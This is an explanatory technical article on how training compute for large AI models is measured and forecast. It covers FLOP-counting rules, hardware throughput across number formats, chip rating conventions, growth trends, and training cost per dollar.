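# Measuring hardware progress for training large AI models: FLOP counts, parallel scaling and effective compute

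## From chips to a trained model: the quantities involved

Training a large AI model is mostly arithmetic. Computers add and multiply numbers, adjusting the model slightly after each round, until its predictions fit the training data. *Training compute* is the total number of these additions and multiplications. Forecasters extrapolate it because it has tracked model performance. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that the prediction error of language models fell smoothly as compute rose, by about 11% for each tenfold increase when the compute was divided well between model size and data. Lawmakers also use training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) examined this threshold for the European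 Commission's research centre in *Training Compute Thresholds*.

Training compute has grown because chips have become faster and because developers have bought more of them and run them for longer. Better training methods have also improved the results from a given amount of compute. Confusing these trends can make a forecast badly wrong, so it helps to keep the quantities separate.

### Operations, chips and tokens

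One floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single addition or multiplication. Total computation is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A chip that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for a day performs 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which older papers call a petaflop/s-day. Much of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication followed by one addition. Chip makers usually count a multiply-accumulate as two FLOP, but some software that tallies operations counts it as one, as Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* notes. Mixing the two conventions puts an estimate off by a factor of two.

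An *accelerator* is a chip designed for the matrix arithmetic of machine learning, such as a GPU from NVIDIA or a TPU from Google. Its memory holds the numbers it works on, and its arithmetic units sit idle when those numbers arrive too slowly. Large training runs need thousands of accelerators, which exchange data over an *interconnect*. The speed depends heavily on the type of connection. *Transformative AI and Compute* gives speeds of up to 600 gigabytes per second between NVIDIA A100 chips over NVIDIA's own links, compared with 64 over a standard connection.

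A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, most of them arranged in matrices. Text enters the model as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In each training *step*, the model processes a *batch* of tokens. A forward pass produces the model's predictions, a backward pass computes how each parameter contributed to the error, and the training software then adjusts the parameters slightly. The number of tokens in the whole run is the batch size multiplied by the number of steps.

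### Six FLOP per parameter per token

For an ordinary language model these definitions lead to a simple rule for training compute. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, derives it for a single matrix with n parameters. In the forward pass, each parameter multiplies one incoming number and the chip adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2n FLOP per token. The backward pass needs two calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the numbers that entered the matrix, so that the layer before it can do its own backward pass (2n). The other finds how the error depends on the parameters themselves (2n). The total is 6n. Summed over a model with N parameters and a run of D tokens:

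training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

The cost of actually changing the parameters hardly matters, because it arises once per step while a batch may hold millions of tokens.

The rule leaves out part of the work of *attention*, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the same text, because comparing tokens with one another involves no parameters. Under Kaplan and colleagues' formula, these comparisons add to the rule's count a share equal to the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token). For a model 16,384 wide, that share is 4% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 67% with texts of 131,072. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives an attention term twice as large in its appendix. In practice, most training text has been short enough for the omission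 to be small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where very long texts made up only about 5% of training, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple rule and 4.06 × 10^25 from the detailed count.

Kaplan and colleagues therefore applied the rule only to models whose width is well above a twelfth of the text length. The European Commission (2025) repeats this condition in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, but mistakenly uses the number of parameters instead of the width. Practically any language model meets that version of the condition, including those for which attention would dominate the computation.

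Chips may also do more arithmetic than the rule requires. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. This adds a second forward pass and brings the total to roughly 8 operations per parameter per token, though the model learns nothing more from the extra arithmetic. In *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026) found that full recomputation on their own system lowered peak memory by about a quarter and training speed by about a fifth.

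So far every parameter has worked on every token, which makes a model *dense*. A *mixture-of-experts* model is sparse. Its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. N in the rule must then be the number of *active* parameters, those that a single token passes through:

active parameters = parameters every token uses + experts chosen × parameters per expert

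A model that routes each token to 4 of its 128 experts uses about 3% of the experts per token, but a larger share of its parameters, because attention and some other parts process every token. The sparse model in *EMO* (2026) has 14 billion parameters, of which 1 billion are active, and its main training run covered 1 trillion tokens. The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × 10^21 FLOP for that run. Using the total parameter count instead would give a figure fourteen times as high.

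Sparsity reduces arithmetic much more than it reduces other demands on the hardware, such as memory and communication. The chips still have to store all 14 billion parameters and keep their copies synchronized. When Tao and colleagues added experts to an early version of their system, training slowed down even though the useful work per token had barely changed.

### The same total from the hardware side

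One can also start from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × time

Peak FLOP/s is the maximum speed listed on the chip's specification sheet. It depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the run uses for useful arithmetic. *Estimation*, the method page for Epoch AI's database of AI models, puts it at around 30–50% for large runs.

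Take a hypothetical run on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds):

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

These inputs are realistic for the mid-2020s. NVIDIA's H100 has a peak close to 10^15 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, and Meta used 16,384 of them for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues put the usual length of leading runs at two to four months. The total is about three times the EU threshold. By the 6ND rule, that is enough to train a dense model with 400 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens. The system would process 1.7 million tokens per second. With batches of 16 million tokens, the run would take about 810,000 steps of just under ten seconds each.

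The two methods must agree if all the inputs are known, because engineers calculate utilisation by dividing the FLOP the model requires by the FLOP the chips could have performed in the same time. Outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, and an example in the European Commission's guidelines suggests that a guess can be far off. An unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters used 370,000 hours of H100 time, which the guidelines convert to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming 50% utilisation. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, three times as many as any other language model in the guidelines' examples. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or they spent much of their time on work the rule does not cover, such as running a larger model to teach the small one.

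This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it knows a model's architecture and data. Erben and colleagues still recommend the hardware method to regulators because it works for unusual training procedures and developers can supply the figures without disclosing how they built the model. They cite earlier work in which the two methods differed by at most a factor of two, even with some guessing, though the Commission's small model looks like an exception.

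Both methods also require deciding which compute counts as training. The European Commission includes the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. If the developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission lets developers leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the recomputation described above. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the compute a project used. The choice used to make little difference because *pre-training*, the long first phase on large amounts of text, made up 90–99% of training compute when the AI Act was drafted, according to Epoch AI. Synthetic data and reasoning training after pre-training have since made the choice more important.

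### Money, methods and growth

Two more relations connect the run to its budget and its result:

number of chips = spending on chips ÷ price per chip

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

At an illustrative price of $30,000 per chip, the 10,000 chips cost $300 million. Only part of that should count toward the cost of the run, since the chips remain useful after the 90 days.

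Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance, relative to a reference method. If the developer's methods need half as much compute as the reference, the factor is 2 and the hypothetical run has an effective compute of about 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The factor may change with scale. In experiments with small models, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) found that one group of innovations gave a combined gain of up to 3.5 times, while another group performed worse than the baseline at the smallest sizes and caught up only as the models grew.

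Because the quantities multiply, so do their yearly growth factors. Epoch AI fitted trends to the largest training runs from 2018 on and found that peak FLOP/s per chip grew by a factor of 1.41 a year, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. The product is 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 ≈ 3.6, but training compute measured directly grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data, because each trend was fitted to a somewhat different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year. Utilisation may have added a factor of 1.1, but that estimate comes from only 22 models.

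On a logarithmic scale, where multiplication becomes addition, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth in that product. Longer runs account for a third, but runs cannot keep lengthening at this pace. If a 90-day run grew 1.53 times longer every year, it would exceed a year in length after a little over three years, and Erben and colleagues report a common view that runs are unlikely ever to exceed a year. If training time stopped growing and the other two trends held, the product would drop from 3.6 to 2.4.

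The same check can be done with costs. As of November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and training costs by a factor of 3.5. Chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, close to the observed 5, although the periods differ and some of the agreement may be luck.

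### Choosing a quantity, and knowing where it came from

The right measure depends on the question. If the developer of the hypothetical run doubles its chips to 20,000 and utilisation holds, the run finishes in 45 days, but its size is still 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is no better. If chips become cheaper, only the cost changes. If the developer finds a better training method, the model improves while the chips, the days and the FLOP all stay the same. Training compute therefore measures how large a run is, while the useful FLOP/s of the whole system determines how long a run of that size takes. Cost depends on chip prices, energy and hours of use. Effective compute is the closest of these measures to how capable the model will be, but it is also the hardest to determine precisely.

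These quantities also differ in how they are known. A *rated* quantity, such as peak FLOP/s, is the manufacturer's specification of what the chip could do under ideal conditions. A *measured* quantity comes from a real run. Tao and colleagues, for example, reported 858 × 10^12 useful FLOP/s per chip when training a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, though they timed the run and calculated the FLOP from a formula. An *inferred* quantity rests on assumptions about things that nobody outside the developer has seen. Algorithmic efficiency is always inferred, and so are most public figures for the compute of leading models. Epoch AI gives its entries 90% confidence ranges, from a factor of 3 either way for the best documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative ones such as GPT-4. At a factor of 31, the range around an estimate of 3 × 10^25 FLOP runs from about 10^24 to nearly 10^27.

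## Peak floating-point throughput and number formats

The peak FLOP/s on a specification sheet is the result of a multiplication, and a manufacturer can work it out before anyone has trained a model on the chip:

peak FLOP/s = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

Google's first TPU, which went into the company's data centres in 2015, is a simple case. It has 65,536 arithmetic units, each of which completes one multiply-accumulate per clock cycle, and its clock runs at 700 million cycles per second. Counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations gives:

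65,536 × 2 × 700,000,000 ≈ 9.2 × 10^13 operations per second

This TPU multiplies integers, so its rating is in operations per second (usually trillions, or TOPS) instead of FLOP/s. The calculation assumes that every unit has new numbers to multiply in every cycle, which real workloads do not sustain.

The formula also helps explain past growth. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) reports that the number of general-purpose cores on a GPU doubled every 3.4 years, while clock speeds rose only about fourfold in more than 15 years. Together, these trends double peak throughput about every 2.3 years, which matches the trend Epoch AI found for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Any faster growth has to come from more operations per unit per cycle. Matrix units, sparsity and smaller number formats all provide this increase, and each requires a choice about what to count.

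### One chip, many ratings

Counting each multiply-accumulate as one operation would halve the TPU's rating. Peak throughput depends even more on which part of the chip does the work. *Vector units* apply the same operation to a list of numbers. *Matrix units*, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, multiply small matrices in a single instruction. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist Dally (2023) explained their advantage in terms of energy. Fetching an instruction and its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, whereas a 16-bit multiply-add takes 1.5, so overhead uses nearly all the energy. A matrix instruction has the same overhead but performs 128 operations, which together take 110 picojoules.

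On NVIDIA's H100, the vector units reach about 67 TFLOP/s (1 TFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s) in the 32-bit format FP32. The matrix units reach 495 TFLOP/s in TF32 (a shortened version of FP32), 990 in 16-bit formats and 1,980 in 8-bit formats.

The rating can double once more through *sparsity*. Since the A100 of 2020, NVIDIA's matrix units have been able to skip half of the multiplications if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Sparse ratings, unlike dense ones, count the skipped multiplications as if the chip had done them. Merritt's *Heeding Huang's Law*, on NVIDIA's blog, says that sparsity simplifies models without compromising their accuracy. Qualcomm's *Dense TOPS vs. sparse TOPS* (2025) says that it tends to lower accuracy and takes extra effort in training. Both companies sell chips, and Qualcomm usually advertises dense ratings. The dense rating is the safer choice for training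 because the chip can skip multiplications only if the weights already contain the required zeros.

Labels often leave it unclear whether a rating is sparse or dense. One of Dally's slides lists the H100 at 1,000 TFLOP/s in TF32 without marking this as the sparse figure. For its newest GPU, Rubin, NVIDIA lists 50,000 TFLOP/s for 4-bit "inference" and 35,000 for 4-bit "training", and discloses only in footnotes that the first number is sparse and the second dense. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported these as 5 times and 3.5 times the performance of Blackwell, the previous generation. Both ratios imply 10,000 TFLOP/s for Blackwell, which is its dense rating, so the fivefold gain compares Rubin's sparse rating with Blackwell's dense one.

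### What the bits do

A floating-point number is stored in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign. The exponent bits select a power of two, and their number sets the range of sizes the format can represent. The mantissa bits divide the interval between one power of two and the next, so their number sets the precision. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. Of the two common 16-bit formats, FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7. BF16 therefore covers nearly the same range as FP32, but with less precision. Its wide range suits training because the numbers involved differ enormously in size.

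The usual FP4 layout has 1 sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit, and can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. Software makes this format usable by grouping numbers into small blocks and storing a scale factor for each block, chosen so that the largest number in the block maps to 6. If the largest number is 0.03, the scale is 0.005 and the smallest nonzero value is 0.0025. If an outlier of 3 enters the block, the scale rises to 0.5, and rounding to the nearest value turns everything below 0.125 into zero.

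*Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a report by NVIDIA, addresses this problem with the company's NVFP4 format. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 numbers, where the older MXFP4 format uses 32, so an outlier reduces the precision of fewer neighbouring values. Its scale factors are also finer because they aren't limited to powers of two, as MXFP4's are. Each block has an 8-bit scale, so a "4-bit" number takes up 4.5 bits.

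Numbers with fewer digits are faster to process mainly because multiplying them takes less energy and circuit area. The circuit combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, as in long multiplication by hand, so halving the number of digits removes about three quarters of the work. In Dally's figures for an older manufacturing process, an FP32 multiplication uses 3.7 picojoules and 7,700 square micrometres of circuit area, compared with 1.1 picojoules and 1,640 square micrometres for FP16.

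Halving the length of the numbers usually only doubles a chip's rated speed, because the rest of the chip shrinks less than the multipliers do. The wiring that feeds the arithmetic units carries a fixed number of bits per cycle, so numbers half as long arrive twice as fast. The chip also adds up the products in a longer format, whatever the input format.

However, this doubling is a design choice, and engineers can choose other ratios. According to NVIDIA, FP4 runs twice as fast as FP8 on Blackwell but three times as fast on Blackwell Ultra, a later version. On Rubin, going from 16 to 8 bits multiplies the rated throughput by 4.4, and going from 8 to 4 bits doubles it.

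Chip makers can halve the number of bits only a few times. Going from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings. Two more would leave a single bit, and even a 2-bit number has only four possible values. Each halving also gives a lasting but one-time gain, since a developer who already trains in FP8 cannot speed up the next run by switching to FP8. The same is true of matrix units and of skipping half of the weights.

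### What low precision costs in model quality

A faster operation helps only if the model still learns when using it. Rounding can impair learning, and the size of this effect can be seen in the *loss*, the usual measure of prediction error in training.

In 2024, *Scaling Laws for Precision* suggested that FP8 was worth using for training but FP4 was not. It found that lowering the precision of training has much the same effect as removing parameters. If the compute used by an operation is proportional to its number of bits, there is a best precision for a given compute budget. Fewer bits allow more operations, but below that precision the additional operations don't make up for the model's loss in performance. The study estimated the best precision at around 7 to 8 bits, regardless of the budget. It fitted this estimate on integer formats, and its floating-point runs, on models with 220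 million to 1.6 billion parameters, gave similar results.

FP8 has since become common, though switching to it can destabilize training. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open language model from Switzerland, describes turning on FP8 after an 8-billion-parameter model had processed about 8 trillion tokens. Training sped up by 26%, far less than the twofold difference in rated throughput, because only part of the computation moved to FP8. The loss immediately rose by about 0.01. After another 300 billion tokens it rose much further, and the developers went back to the earlier checkpoint and the longer format. They later trained stably in FP8 by changing the order of operations within the model's layers.

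FP4 requires more safeguards. NVIDIA's 2025 recipe keeps the most sensitive layers in a format with more bits, because training diverged when every layer used FP4. It also applies a random Hadamard transform, a reversible operation that mixes neighbouring numbers to spread outliers across a block. Finally, it rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. For example, 2.4 lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, so it is rounded to 3 with a probability of 40% and to 2 otherwise.

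Four sets of experiments each compared the losses of a model trained in FP4 and the same model trained in a longer format. NVIDIA tested its recipe on a 12-billion-parameter model and, in *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), on a mixture-of-experts model with 8 billion active parameters. *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) used a 3-billion-parameter model and also applied 4-bit numbers to attention and the optimizer (the software that adjusts the parameters). *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) tried ten FP4 recipes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

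| Model | Training tokens | Compared with | Extra loss in FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 10 trillion | FP8 | below 1% for most of the run, slightly above 1.5% at the end |
| 8 billion active parameters | 1 trillion | BF16 | below 0.6% |
| 3 billion parameters | 64 billion | BF16 | 0.84% |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 160 billion | BF16 | 0.87% to 6.53%, depending on the recipe |

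Kaplan and colleagues' trend gives a rough estimate of how much compute these percentages represent. If loss falls by 11% for each tenfold increase in compute, a run with about 18% less compute would reach a loss 1% higher. An excess of 1.5% corresponds to about a quarter less compute, and 6.53% to about 70% less. Blackwell's FP4 rating is four times its BF16 rating, so a 1% excess would offset little of the gain in speed, while the 6.53% excess of the worst of the ten recipes would offset nearly all of it. That recipe used MXFP4 without the transformation that spreads outliers, and adding the transformation reduced the excess to 2.11%. These figures come from single batches at the end of each run, so small differences between recipes mean little.

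The actual speed-up is also smaller than the ratings suggest. In NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter model, 16% of the main matrix layers stayed in BF16. If all these layers are the same size and the other 84% run four times as fast, the layers together take 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the original time, a speed-up of 2.7 times. Attention also stayed in higher-precision formats, which reduces the overall speed-up further.

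Higher loss does not always lead to worse test scores. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for the same model trained in FP8. It did worse on coding (56.67% against 59.52%), but NVIDIA suspects that gap is noise in the tests. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes an experiment that switched a later model from NVFP4 to an 8-bit format after 19 trillion tokens to see whether quality would recover. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so the final model was trained in NVFP4 throughout, with the sensitive layers in longer formats as before.

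Forecasts depend more on whether the penalty grows with scale than on its present size, and the evidence on growth is mixed. In NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 experiments, the gap was smaller for the larger of two models. *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models with 10 million to 324 million parameters and found that the gap shrank as compute grew but did not disappear, including in longer runs with up to 124 billion parameters. The same study got closer to BF16 by reassigning the four bits, with 1 for the exponent and 2 for the mantissa, so the penalty depends on how the bits are allocated as well as how many there are.

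However, the gap in the 10-trillion-token run widened late in training, when the developers lowered the learning rate. Short experiments may end before this happens. NVIDIA also found that small models and short runs did not need all the safeguards the large run did.

The largest runs offer only indirect evidence, because nobody is likely to pay for a complete second run in BF16. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and continued training them in BF16. The FP4 and BF16 losses differed by no more than 0.28% at first. After another 74 billion tokens, they differed by about a third of a percent for the two earlier copies. Training became unstable after the 16-trillion-token copy was taken, and switching to BF16 did not stabilize it, which suggests that FP4 was not the cause. The test cannot show how good a model trained in BF16 from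 the start would have been. Most of the evidence from long runs also comes from NVIDIA, which has an interest in FP4 because it sells the chips that support it.

### Comparing machines that use different formats

In 2025 Google announced its seventh-generation TPU in *Ironwood*. A system of 9,216 of these chips has a peak of 42.5 exaFLOP/s (1 exaFLOP/s is 10^18 FLOP/s). Google described this as more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer, at 1.7 exaFLOP/s. However, Google's figure is for 8-bit arithmetic and El Capitan's is for 64-bit, as Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* pointed out. Google's figure was also a theoretical peak, while El Capitan's was a measured benchmark result.

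TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* reports that the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan redid Google's comparison with peak figures in the same format. He put El Capitan at 87.36 exaFLOP/s in FP8, about twice the speed of the Ironwood system, so Google's claim was off by a factor of about 50.

*Total Processing Performance* (TPP) is a unit meant to make chips comparable across formats:

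TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bits per operation

Total processing performance (TPP) comes from US export controls. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (BIS, 2023) introduced it to replace an earlier measure, "bits x TOPS", after companies complained that the industry did not define an operation consistently. TPP settles most of the counting choices. It counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, uses dense ratings, and takes the highest value if a chip's formats give different ones. BIS (2026) was still using TPP limits for chip exports to China.

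The H100 has a TPP of about 15,840, whether calculated from its 16-bit throughput (990 × 16) or its 8-bit throughput (1,980 × 8). The results match because its throughput doubles when the bit length halves. TPP assumes this ratio is normal, counting one 16-bit operation as equivalent to two 8-bit operations or four 4-bit ones.

This assumption can fail in two ways. If a model trains as well in FP8 as in BF16, an FP8 operation does as much useful work as a BF16 one, and counting it as half understates the gain from using FP8. A chip's high TPP can also come from formats that a developer cannot use. Rubin's TPP is 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits but only 64,000 at 16 bits, so a developer who trains in BF16 gets less than half the throughput that the higher figure implies.

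Multiplying throughput by bit width would not have corrected Google's comparison either. Google's figures give 42.5 × 8 = 340 for Ironwood and 1.7 × 64 = 109 for El Capitan, which still puts Ironwood ahead. The ranking is correct only when El Capitan is also measured in its best format, as the official definition requires.

An *H100-equivalent* is a simpler unit that is convenient for adding up different chips. It expresses a quantity of hardware as the number of H100s with the same rated performance. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies TPUs to Google, shipped about 65% more chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Shipments grew faster in H100-equivalents, doubling to 2 million, because the newer chips are more powerful. The conversion still depends on the number format. One Rubin GPU equals 4 H100s at 16 bits and about 9 at 8 bits. If each chip uses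 its shortest floating-point format, 4 bits for Rubin and 8 for the H100, one Rubin equals about 18 H100s.

### The same four chips under three rules

The choice of format affects growth rates as well as comparisons between chips. The table gives dense ratings for the A100, H100, Blackwell and Rubin, NVIDIA's successive main data-centre GPUs between 2020 and 2026. Blackwell's figures are calculated from the ratios already mentioned. Rubin's 35,000 TFLOP/s is 3.5 times Blackwell's FP4 rating, and Blackwell's FP4 rating is four times its BF16 rating.

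| GPU | 16-bit TFLOP/s | TFLOP/s in the shortest floating-point format | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 312 (16-bit) | 4,992 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 1,980 (FP8) | 15,840 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 2,500 | 10,000 (FP4) | 40,000 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 35,000 (FP4) | 140,000 |
| Total growth | 12.8 times | 112 times | 28 times |
| Doubling time | 20 months | 11 months | 16 months |

The doubling times assume 6.25 years between the A100's launch in May 2020 and Rubin's arrival in the second half of 2026. If each rate continued for ten years, performance would grow by a factor of about 60 under the 16-bit rule, 200 under TPP and 1,900 under the shortest-format rule. The three measures differed most in the latest generation, from Blackwell to Rubin, when 16-bit speed rose by a factor of only 1.6 while FP4 speed and TPP both rose by 3.5.

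Comparing chips in a single fixed format can also mislead. Dally's charts track NVIDIA's chips in 8-bit integer operations, which the A100 performs at a dense rate of 624 TOPS and the H100 at 1,980. A table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists Rubin at 250. A trend line for this format would show NVIDIA's chips becoming about eight times slower since 2022, but the company has moved that capacity to 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

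The most informative series for training forecasts measures speed in the format that developers use at each date. If that was a 16-bit format on the A100 and is FP8 on Rubin, speed has grown by a factor of 56, doubling about every 13 months. Only part of this growth can continue, because a factor of 4.4 comes from the step from 16 to 8 bits on Rubin. Once developers stop moving to shorter formats, growth falls back to the rate for a fixed format.

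### Twentyfold or a thousandfold in ten years

Two well-known accounts of the decade before 2023 seem to contradict each other. Epoch AI's 2023 study of 47 machine-learning accelerators and another 1,948 GPUs finds that FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years, or grew about 20-fold in ten years. Dally's 2023 lecture shows NVIDIA's single-chip performance rising a thousandfold over about the same time, a trend known as Huang's law, after the company's chief executive.

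Dally's chart and Epoch AI's trend are both right about the chips. The chart shows throughput rising about 1,000-fold, from 3.94 TFLOP/s in FP32 on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 TFLOP/s in sparse 8-bit arithmetic on the H100. The H100 reaches about 67 TFLOP/s in FP32 on its vector units, which is 17 times the K20X's throughput and close to Epoch AI's trend. The remaining factor of 60 comes from counting different operations, with matrix units and 8-bit numbers accounting for a factor of 30 and sparsity for a factor of 2.

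Dally's chart measures inference (running a finished model), which tolerates low precision and sparsity better than training does. For training in dense 16-bit arithmetic, the gain from the K20X to the H100 was about 250-fold.

Dally divided the thousandfold gain among its causes:

16 (number format) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (manufacturing process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

The sizes of these factors depend partly on how the total gain is divided. The Next Platform attributed only a factor of 4 to shorter numbers and 100 to chip architecture. Going from 32 to 8 bits yields a factor of 4 if the benefit is proportional to the number of bits, as in TPP, and 16 if it is proportional to the square of that number, as Dally assumes for multiplication. A larger factor for the number format leaves a smaller one for architecture. Neither list includes power. Dally's factor for the manufacturing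 process measures performance per watt, but the H100 draws 700 watts and the K20X drew 235, so some of the extra speed came from using three times the power.

Dally extended the account to Blackwell in a lecture in Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). The total had risen to a factor of 5,000 over 12 years. He now credited number formats with a factor of 32 and the manufacturing process with a factor of 3. A Blackwell GPU consists of two pieces of silicon, each about as large as manufacturers can make, and Dally said that NVIDIA had "kind of cheated a little bit" by counting them as one GPU.

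The latest fivefold gain, from the H100 to Blackwell, thus includes a factor of 2 from the step from 8 to 4 bits and another factor of 2 from the second piece of silicon, which leaves 1.25 for everything else. This agrees with the dense 16-bit ratings, where Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, or about 1.26 times as fast per piece of silicon.

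## Performance per dollar and per watt

NVIDIA's flagship data-centre GPU cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. If the newer chip, the H100, had been only six times as fast as the older P100, a developer with a fixed budget would have gained nothing from it. In fact it performed 17 times as much computation per dollar. Forecasters divide speed by price because this splits the growth of compute into a part that comes from bigger budgets and a part that comes from better value:

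FLOP/s bought = spending × FLOP/s per dollar

Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the remaining factor of about 1.7 comes from higher spending. Spending can't grow faster than the economy forever, so a forecaster needs to know how fast computing power would grow without the growth in spending.

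### Which price

Reported prices for the same chip vary. In 2024, analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, while the research firm SemiAnalysis reported sales at $20,000 to $23,000. Public listings for H100 servers came to about $35,000 per GPU. Epoch AI collected these reports for its chip sales data. It also collected a statement by NVIDIA's chief executive that the company had earned $100 billion from 4 million chips of the H100's generation, which implies an average of $25,000 per chip. Official list prices are now rare. The last one for a flagship may have been NVIDIA's 2020 price of $199,000 for a server with eight A100s, or about $25,000 per GPU, although a single A100 cost about $10,000 in 2023.

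The price of a chip also excludes the server and network it needs. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that a server costs about 1.64 times as much as the chips inside it, and that the network between servers multiplies the total by another 1.23. A chip in a working cluster therefore costs about twice as much as the chip alone.

A cluster outlives the training run, so Cottier and colleagues charge the run only for the value the hardware loses in the meantime:

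hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

A year has 8,760 hours, and the factor of 0.32 is the yearly rate at which hardware loses value if new chips offer 38% more performance per dollar each year. The table applies several definitions of cost to the hypothetical run from the first section, in which 10,000 new chips at $30,000 each perform 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. It assumes that each chip uses 1,500 watts, including cooling and other overhead, and that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

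| What counts as the cost | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | $300 million | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| Buying the chips, servers and network | $605 million | 5.1 × 10^16 |
| Value the chips lose in 90 days | $24 million | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Value the whole cluster loses in 90 days | $48 million | 6.4 × 10^17 |
| The cluster's loss of value plus electricity | $51 million | 6.0 × 10^17 |
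| Renting from a cloud provider | about $100 million | 3 × 10^17 |

The rental figure follows from Cottier and colleagues' finding that estimates based on public cloud prices are about twice as high on average. They consider these estimates too high for leading developers, who usually own their hardware or negotiate private rates.

The highest and lowest cost estimates for the same run on the same chips differ by a factor of 25. Growth rates depend much less on how cost is defined. For the largest models since 2016, Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year when they counted energy and the hardware's lost value, and 2.5 when they used either rental prices or the hardware's purchase price. A forecaster can use any of these definitions for a trend, but the starting cost and the budget should use the same definition. For example, GPT-4's final training run cost about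 $40 million in energy and lost hardware value, while the hardware it ran on cost about $800 million to buy.

Under the depreciation method, faster hardware progress makes a training run on existing chips more expensive, because those chips lose value faster. If performance per dollar grew by 49% a year instead of 38%, the cluster in the example would lose $60 million in value instead of $48 million.

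FLOP per dollar also depends on the assumed life of a chip. In its 2023 study, Epoch AI divided the price of a chip by the computation it could perform in two years. But from the V100 on, the median time between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. Doubling the assumed life doubles the FLOP per dollar at every date, but doesn't change the growth rate.

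### How much of the cost is hardware

Cottier and colleagues attribute an average of 44% of the hardware and energy cost of the final training run to accelerators, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network between servers and 9% to energy. Halving the price of accelerators would therefore lower this cost by only 22% if the other prices stayed the same.

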